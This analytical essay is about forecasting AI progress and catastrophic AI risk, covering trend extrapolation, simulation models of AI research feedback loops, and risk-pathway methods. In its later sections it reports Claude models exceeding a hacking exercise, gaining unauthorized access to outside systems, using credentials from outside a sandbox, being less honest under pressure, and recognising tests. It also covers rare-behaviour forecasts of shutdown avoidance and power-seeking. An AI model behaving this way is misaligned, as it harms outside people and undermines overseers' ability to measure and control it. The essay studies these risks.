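Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The largest errors did underestimate progress, including the forecasts for MATH, the assumption about algorithms in the biological anchors report, and METR's original doubling time. But people also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred. Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark for 2025, then underestimated time horizons for 2026. Outside AI, Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower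 than predicted at long range, though the difference was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

So a forecaster can't correct the errors by moving every date forward. The direction of the errors also varies by field. In August, Cotra reviewed ten predictions about specific tasks in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was far ahead, while video and practical organization were roughly on schedule, and no AI had come close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

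The errors are also not independent, because METR's first trend and Cotra's January forecast both underestimated the same acceleration in time horizons. The AI Futures Project also responded to METR's new measurements. Its forecasts had moved later during 2025, but early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Counting these cases separately would exaggerate the evidence that forecasters are too cautious.

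### Trends that people stopped discussing

The trends people still discuss are mostly the ones that lasted. Processor clock speeds rose exponentially for decades, then nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and people now cite that trend as proof that exponential growth can last.

Suppose there are 100 trends, each with a 15% chance of ending in any year. After seven years about 32 are left, all with perfect records. Each still has a 15% chance of ending in the next year, and more than half will end within five years. If some trends are less likely to end than others, they will make up a larger share of the survivors, so a long record is some evidence that a trend will last, but weaker evidence than it seems.

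The technology hindcasts have this problem too. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to remove. Nagy and colleagues included every technology with at least ten years of unbroken data, which excludes any that failed early.

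Lists of promising technologies made in advance avoid this bias because they include the failures. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined such predictions by *MIT Technology Review* and found that they had done poorly. It suggests that watching for technologies that are already improving rapidly might work better. This supports trend forecasting, but only for technologies that have already begun to succeed.

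### From capability forecasts to forecasts of harm

The 2025 survey offers a small test of whether people who predict AI capability well also predict its dangers well, because the same people answered questions about both. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. Scored by average squared error, these forecasts were slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

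Three questions are too few to prove much, and the ratings describe what models could help someone do rather than harm that has happened. But forecasts of wider effects were also poor. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and 0.625% did. Epoch AI suggests that good data to extrapolate from was scarcer for such effects.

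*AI 2027* has a similar record. Its authors say their biggest error was their forecast of public attention to AI. China also had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario predicted. The blog Second Thoughts quotes one author as saying that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared".

Survey respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Both groups could predict next year's scores, so we can't use their accuracy to decide which group to believe about catastrophe.

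Forecasts of catastrophe itself are much harder to check. In January, Cotra put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI during 2026 at 0.5%. A year without such a loss would only slightly favor her forecast over one of 5%, because the two forecasts give that outcome probabilities of 99.5% and 95%. If the risk stayed the same every year, it would take about 50 such years for the evidence to favor Cotra's figure by ten to one.

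## Can simulations of AI progress do the work of climate models?

Some forecasters have built simulations that compute AI progress from its causes instead of extending a curve. A simulation has separate terms for inputs such as chips and researchers, so a user can change one and see the effect on the rest. Unlike a trend line, it can also account for AI systems now doing part of the research that improves AI, which could make future progress faster than past progress.

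The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most detailed of these simulations. It has 33 parameters and predicts when AI will reach milestones such as automating all of an AI company's coding. The project runs it many times with different parameter values to get a range of dates.

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, closely resembles an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Both divide AI research into many tasks. They use comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute would be enough to automate all the tasks, then estimate how much less would automate the first 20%. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give human-level AI in 2034. Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

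METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with only eight parameters. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. The model's simplicity makes it easier to check, but its projections still span four orders of magnitude, with AI becoming between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035 in most runs.

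### The feedback loop

The models differ in detail, but all of them contain roughly this loop:

1. AI systems take over some research tasks, so a company gets more research work done.
2. Researchers and AI systems use this work, together with computing power for experiments, to find better methods.
3. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so the same compute produces a more capable model. Each further gain is harder to find.
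4. Efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how capable the next model is.
5. The more capable model takes over more research tasks, and the loop starts again.

In GATE, the speed of the loop depends heavily on the gap in effective compute between 20% automation and full automation. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 100-fold gap takes 1.7 years to cross and a 10,000-fold gap takes 3.4 years, before counting any speedup from automation.

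The AI Futures Model divides research into coding and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, automating coding helps at first, but an AI company soon runs short of computing power for experiments. After that, most of the speedup has to come from choosing better experiments.

### One exponent

GATE and Davidson's model use an equation from the economics of innovation to convert research into efficiency. In a simple form, it is

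growth rate of S = c × R / S^β

Here S is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, for example, doubling efficiency halves the growth that the same research effort produces.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(1−β), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

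| β | Each doubling compared with the previous one | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0.9 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 11 years |
| 1.0 | The same length | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.1 | 7% longer | 14 years | 42 years |
| 1.2 | 15% longer | 20 years | 101 years |

When β is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and when β is above 1, each takes more. The two cases would be hard to tell apart from early data. The first three doublings take 2.8 years if β is 0.9 and 3.2 years if it is 1.1, a difference of five months. If β is 0.8, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 7.7 years, so a modeler has to add a ceiling on efficiency that doesn't come from the equation.

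The answer also depends on how heavily research relies on experiments. If labor and experimental computing power matter equally, research effort is proportional to the square root of each. With a fixed number of chips, R grows as S^0.5, and progress accelerates only if β is below 0.5. A β of 0.8, which gave explosive growth in the table, now makes each doubling 23% longer than the one before.

The AI Futures Model has a similar dividing line. It estimates how fast AI would speed up research if only research taste improved. With the median settings, each doubling of the speedup takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter. Growing computing power and better coding also contribute, so progress can accelerate for a while even in the other 62%. The outcomes range from superintelligence within months of automating research to a feedback loop that fades until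 the company gets more chips.

### Where the numbers come from

The AI Futures Project says openly that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The main ones are:

| Parameter | Source of the value |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Measured for the past, judged for the future |
| Doubling time of time horizons | Fitted to METR's data, then adjusted by judgment |
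| Whether those doublings get shorter | Judged |
| Time horizon needed to automate all coding | Judged |
| Current speedup from AI coding tools | Judged, using surveys and studies |
| How much better the top researchers' experiments are than the median researcher's | The authors' estimate |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Fitted to AI progress on other abilities |
| How quickly ideas become harder to find | The authors' estimate, which leans toward fast progress |

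A value set by judgment can change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed to automate coding from 3 years to 1 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every 4 months, as he estimates, this change alone makes the forecast about 6 months earlier.

The authors later looked for something better to extrapolate. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, they concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simplified version, the speedup minus 1 doubles every 5 months. Starting from Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speedup in August 2026, it reaches the 20-fold speedup that he associates with full automation after

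5 × log₂(19/1) = 21 months

or in May 2028. The current speedup is hard to measure, though. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

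The forecasters found it somewhat encouraging that methods based on time horizons, coding speedups and revenue gave similar dates for full automation of coding. But the methods are not fully independent, since the same people chose the parameters and all three feed into the same larger model. Agreement among climate models is also weaker evidence when the models share code.

### The AI 2027 model and its critics

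The AI Futures Model replaced a simpler simulation that the group published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. Two months later, the pseudonymous blogger titotal examined that simulation's code and methods in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Much of the criticism concerned the simulation's assumption that time horizons might grow superexponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

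If each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, the starting horizon can have little effect on the forecast. Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A system that starts with a one-hour horizon reaches 2,000 hours, or a work year, after 41 months. A system that starts at one second, 3,600 times lower, gets there after 55 months. With a constant doubling time of 6 months, the lower start would add almost 6 years. Infinitely many of the shrinking doublings fit into 60 months, so the projected horizon becomes infinite in five years from any starting point.

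The AI Futures Project defends a curve of this general kind on theoretical grounds. If AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, no finite time horizon describes them, so the trend must bend upward at some point. This is a reasonable argument that the bend will happen if AI gets that far, but we can't infer from it when the bend starts or how sharp it is. In December 2025, replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delayed Kokotajlo's forecast for automated coding by 5 years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time seen since 2024 brought it forward to 2030.

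Eli Lifland, who wrote much of the 2025 simulation, checked titotal's critique for factual errors before it appeared. He agreed with some of the objections and updated the model in June, but titotal wrote that most of the objections still applied. They also disagreed about what a model is for. Titotal wanted a strong theoretical justification or a successful test against existing data before anyone based decisions on a model. Lifland considered the simulation the "least bad" model available and thought that publishing it let others see the reasoning and improve it. That is a good reason to publish it, but the best available model can still deserve little confidence.

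The group went on to make much larger changes. With median settings, the 2025 simulation predicted a superhuman AI programmer in January 2027 if growth was superexponential. The new model predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedup from AI before it can automate all coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
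| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The first change corrected a serious mistake. In the old simulation, β was unintentionally set to zero, which implied that if AI permanently doubled research output, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. A programming error had also exaggerated the help from AI systems that could do only part of the work.

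These revisions changed the authors' views more than all the new data they had seen. The error bars on the old forecast came from varying the parameters, so they couldn't cover a missing term in the equations. In December Lifland tried to allow for such mistakes by setting his own median at mid-2032, later than the new model's late 2030, mainly because the model might contain unknown errors and because it left out possible shortages of training data. The IPCC made a similar adjustment for sea level when it treated the models' 5–95% range as only "likely".

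### Evidence from inside Anthropic

If the feedback loop is already running, AI companies should be making faster progress than their computing power alone can explain. In 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for signs of this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

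The main public evidence on whether AI progress has sped up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less specialized for benchmarks than other companies' models. METR concludes that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a ratio near 1.3 or 3.

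METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Even with full access, METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

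Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply for the loop. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument runs backward from capability to research work:

1. Effective compute depends on both chips and algorithms. If AI speeds up only algorithms, their rate of improvement has to rise by more than a factor of 2, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
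2. Better algorithms need experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. After months of faster progress, the easier ideas are gone, so the speedup now has to be larger still, perhaps about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is consistent with Cotra's calculation. But the calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't also be evidence that AI did. Self-reports are weak evidence, and other estimates are far lower. In July, Kwa (2026) inferred a speedup of more than 2 times from Anthropic's statement that each contributor was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though Kwa notes that others at METR disagreed with this conclusion. Estimates for the first step in the loop range from almost no speedup to 12 times, but they come from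 different months and cover different kinds of work.

The result also matters for policy because one threshold in Anthropic's safety rules is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's analyses give speedups both above and below that threshold.

### Could reinforcement learning explain the speedup?

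The estimated size of the acceleration depends on when it is assumed to have started. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic estimated the change in April 2026, just after testing Claude Mythos Preview. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With a break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

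A single large jump could create much of this apparent acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone fit a jump at Mythos with no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models that METR included make that explanation much harder to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a combination, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, and finds that it fits the data well.

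Nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's progress sped up but suspects the cause was reinforcement learning, which gave OpenAI the same boost earlier. If AI research assistants had added a second acceleration, one might expect progress in the leading models to have doubled in speed twice, to about four times the original rate. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its speed once. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because the assistants weren't good enough then.

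METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can get more from the same compute by moving it into reinforcement learning. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and may have good reasons for its estimate of 80%, but the public can't examine them. METR also accepts that other causes probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Reinforcement learning could therefore have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could be sustaining it.

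After a one-time gain, Anthropic's scores should rise along a new, steeper straight line, or slow once reinforcement learning becomes expensive to expand. With a strong feedback loop, the line should keep getting steeper. A year of scores is too short to tell which explanation is right, especially when the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis.

OpenAI's experience is another possible test. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that if AI assistance were nearly doubling Anthropic's progress, OpenAI should see a large effect too, since its models are not far behind. It cites a November report from OpenAI as showing that researchers' use of AI has risen about 900% since July and the amount of code written has risen steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost leveled off. One would expect this if computing power for experiments had become the bottleneck.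 It weakens the case for a fast loop but doesn't refute it, because AI could still help researchers choose better experiments.

### Revising the model after a surprise

The AI Futures Project treated METR's assessment as a test of its model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even under the model's most aggressive settings, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. They all now expect an AI that can replace every human AI researcher sometime in 2027, if companies don't deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put only a 50% chance on such a system before 2029.

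One of their methods kept only the simulations that had reached a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026. The median date for replacing human researchers in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the date moved later, because the speedup then had to grow more slowly than in most of the runs they had first kept. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

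Climate scientists also discard simulations that disagree with observations, but here more than 96% of the runs failed a single test. The remaining few could have the right parameter values, or the model's equations could be wrong and the match accidental. Lifland and colleagues considered errors in both the parameters and the model's design, but did not firmly conclude which caused the failures.

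The observation is also uncertain. If Anthropic's true acceleration is 1.3 rather than 2, and AI causes 80% of it, the AI-driven part is only about 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so this result would call for a much smaller revision. METR was not the authors' only source, but they say it was their most important one.

### What conservation laws add

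Climate models also contain numbers chosen by judgment, especially in the formulas for clouds, but physical laws limit their effects. However a modeler tunes the clouds, energy that enters the simulated planet must either leave it or warm something. Scientists can compare the simulated energy flows with satellite measurements. Clouds still leave climate sensitivity quite uncertain, but within a range of a few degrees.

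AI simulations have one constraint of this kind. A chip running an experiment can't train a model at the same time, so the uses of computing power have to add up to the total. No known law constrains algorithmic efficiency in a similar way. The table for β shows equations that look almost identical for the first three years but later differ by decades. The AI Futures Model eventually levels off at the limits of intelligence, but nobody knows how to measure those limits independently.

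The paper suggests that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has, and it cautions against confidently extending the time-horizon trend for 30 years. Some of its simulations nevertheless run into the 2050s, which it acknowledges makes a large departure from reality more likely. AI forecasters have no way to measure where a trend will break, as an engineer can test steel to find where a spring will deform.

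The simulations do better on interventions because they include a term for computing power. If a government halves the chips available for experiments, and labor and experiments matter equally, research output initially falls by 29%. If labor matters four times as much, output falls by only 13%, and if researchers can't substitute labor for experiments at all, it may fall by half. Until someone measures how far labor can replace experiments, the simulations can only show that the size of the fall depends on it.

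Simulations of AI progress have a short and mixed record against new data. In July, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on the measures in *AI 2027* was running at about 75% of the predicted pace. METR's estimate of research speedup is about five months ahead of the scenario. But Naam finds that the scenario's figures for the length of tasks that AI completes inside companies are more than 110 times OpenAI's. Early climate projections were also imperfect, but most got the physics about right decades in advance.

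Even a successful simulation of AI progress would stop well short of simulating a catastrophe. The AI Futures Model mainly predicts how far AI can automate and speed up AI research, and describes its calculations of milestones for general ability as very rough. It has no equations for what a superhuman AI researcher would try to do or whether people could stop it.

Better data could improve the part of the loop that the model does cover. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would rather extrapolate a series of high-quality coding-speedup studies, run every six months, than METR's time horizons. Companies could run such studies with their own researchers, and also give similar teams different amounts of computing power for experiments. The results would replace two of the model's most important guesses with measurements.

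## What lies between a capability forecast and a catastrophe?

An AI system could complete a year of research without harming anyone. Before its abilities led to a catastrophe, at least four more things would have to happen:

1. The system tends to act harmfully, or someone uses it to do harm.
2. It has access to something it can do harm with, such as other people's computers, money or laboratory equipment.
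3. Safeguards and defenders fail to stop it.
4. The damage becomes irreversible.

Trends in loss, index scores and time horizons include none of the steps between a capability and a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. Harm also depends on who uses a system, whom they target and how well the target defends itself.

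### The evidence on each step

Developers have the most data on harmful tendencies, but the measured rates depend heavily on the circumstances. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

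Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts from its own tests, training and other internal work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems, or about 1 in 120 million transcripts. That rate is about 25 million times lower than the institute's. But in a first scan, only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to justify a closer look, so in most of them the model probably had no opportunity to break into an outside system.

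Access is therefore a separate step, and it can depend on human error. In all four cases, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test. A capability forecast can't anticipate such a mistake. Developers also control access deliberately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. The two products therefore pose different risks despite having the same pretraining loss.

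Data on safeguards are harder to interpret. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. The filter may have become better at recognizing harmless requests, but a weaker filter would also block fewer requests. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data on how many harmful requests got through.

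Defenders benefit from capable models too. In one test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Attackers could also use that ability, and the score doesn't measure which side gains more. Mozilla, for example, has used successive Claude models to find and fix bugs in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers told Pogorelec that each round leaves fewer and subtler bugs.

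We have no direct data on irreversible damage to humanity and can never have much, because historians can study only disasters that people survived. Grey and Segerie call a disaster catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, and existential when humanity can never recover its potential. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans and the 1918 flu killed 50 to 100 million people, but societies recovered from both.

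Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs its own explanation because people live in many places and under many conditions. Anyone who predicts it has to show why intervention and adaptation would fail and why nobody would survive. Permanent loss of control might not need a disaster, because institutions could gradually hand decisions to AI systems until people had no realistic way of taking them back.

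### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that AI will reach some dangerous level of capability. For each of the four later steps, the forecaster knows only that the probability, given the earlier steps, is between 0.05 and 0.5. At the low end, the chance of catastrophe is

0.95 × 0.05⁴ = 0.000006

and at the high end it is

0.95 × 0.5⁴ = 0.06

The estimated probability of catastrophe ranges from about 6 in a million to 6 in 100, a factor of 10,000. Complete certainty about capability would raise both ends by about 5% and leave that factor unchanged. Narrowing the probability of a single later step to between 0.2 and 0.4 would reduce the factor to 2,000.

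The numbers are invented, and the full range is somewhat pessimistic because it allows the forecaster to be as wrong as possible in the same direction at every step. If the errors are instead unrelated, and each step is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the possible answers fall between about 7 in 100,000 and 5 in 1,000, a factor of 80. But the errors probably are related, since someone who overrates safeguards may well overrate society's ability to recover too.

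The steps can also be correlated, and ignoring this can make the estimated risk far too low. Suppose each of the four later steps has an average probability of 0.2. If they are independent, the probability of all four is 0.0016. But suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that AI systems are very good at deception, and each step has a probability of 0.8 in that case and about 0.13 otherwise. The average for each step is still 0.2, but the probability of all four is 0.041, 26 times higher.

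Capability could itself be the common cause. A more capable system may be better at gaining access and evading safeguards, so progress can raise the later probabilities as well as the first one. The illustration leaves this out because it treats capability as a threshold that AI either reaches or doesn't. A forecast of how far AI will pass the threshold could matter much more than the 5% suggests, but only to someone who knows how the later steps depend on capability.

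Catastrophe could also come about by many routes. Ten independent routes with a probability of 0.5% each give a 4.9% chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki reject a single multiplication of probabilities for all of AI risk, partly because there are many routes. For example, a person misusing AI can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, while a system acting on its own needs much more. They add that routes can share vulnerabilities, so forecasters can't combine their probabilities as if the routes were independent.

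Another objection is that long chains produce low estimates almost automatically, because people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 1 and each added step lowers the total. With four later steps at 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 6%. Splitting each step in two and giving each half 0.5 cuts the total to 0.4%, although nothing about the world has changed. Each half would need a probability of about 0.71 to keep the total at 6%. A forecaster can check for this problem by also estimating the total directly and trying to explain any difference.

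These objections are good reasons to distrust a very low product, but they mostly raise the estimate without making it more precise.

### Forecasting rare behavior

A more direct approach is to extrapolate harmful behavior itself. Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users may then send it billions. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm can be improbable in any one interaction and still likely over a year of use. If one conversation in 100 million leads to serious harm and a system has a billion conversations a year, we should expect about ten cases a year, but a test with 1,000 conversations would almost certainly find none.

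Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to get more information from a small test. A model's answers vary, so a query that fails to produce dangerous instructions on the first try may succeed once in 10,000 tries. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. The method works as follows:

1. Measure p for every query in the test, for example by sampling many answers to each.
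2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare they are.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The line has the form

−ln(−ln p) = c + s ln n

where p is the elicitation probability expected for the worst of n queries, and c and s are the fitted constants. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them, called the Gumbel distribution.

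Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Extending the line gives:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who saw no dangerous answers in the first 1,000 queries would have good reason to worry about a million.

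Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

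The method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The method also worked for some misaligned behavior. Jones and colleagues gave a model different background instructions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The error rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the small sample made a bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. Choosing an answer on a test may also differ from acting on it.

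This extrapolation has a better theoretical basis than most trends in AI forecasting, and its users can check it by running more queries. But it assumes that queries after release will resemble those in the test. Attackers change their methods when a model resists them, and people find new uses for more capable models. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, all to the same model. They provide no basis for predicting how its successor will behave.

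### Misbehavior from one model to the next

Anthropic's 2026 models show how difficult that prediction would be. In one test, the company put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine what they can do. Pogorelec reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside it:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
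| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A forecast that this behavior would increase with capability would have been wrong by more than a factor of ten. The drop isn't a safe basis for a forecast either. Developers can train a model to avoid a problem once they know about it, so the rate partly depends on what they have recently tried to fix.

Other kinds of misbehavior changed differently. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison when it worked as an agent without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In the same assessment, one type of unwanted action occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than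 pursuing a goal of its own. No single number or trend could cover all of these kinds of misbehavior.

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checks a model's internal activity for signs that it is treating a situation as a test and that this affects a substantive choice. The company found such signs in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

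If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, the measured rate of misbehavior will be too low. If Mythos 5.2 recognized the sandbox test 43% of the time and never misbehaved when it did, its 3.1% overall rate would correspond to 5.4% in the scenarios it took to be real, a fairly modest correction. If it recognized 95% of the scenarios, the rate would be 62%. We don't know whether a correction is needed, because cheema finds that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

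Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes and that dangerous tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

### Fault trees and pathway models

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the risk of disasters that have rarely or never happened. They begin with failures of a plant's individual parts, which are much more common. A fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree traces a single failure, such as a leaking pipe, forward through the success or failure of each safety system. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of both methods.

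Suppose a reactor loses cooling if both of its pumps fail or if the power fails. If each pump has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. If the power has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the total chance of losing cooling is about 11 in 10,000, and most of it comes from the shared power supply. The same structure can represent the correlations and alternative routes that a single chain of probabilities leaves out. An engineer can also estimate the 1% by testing pumps.

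These methods assume that engineers can list the important ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for AI systems that people use for almost anything, and whose errors may not be obvious. Most current models also assume that none of their parameters are correlated, which is rarely justified. A model with 10 parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. Bayesian networks help by representing how each probability depends on others, but in their standard form they can't represent feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to one another.

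Most pathway models of AI catastrophe therefore contain no numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six types of risk, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Each map runs from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. People can use such a map to find places to intervene, but not to work out how likely the outcome is.

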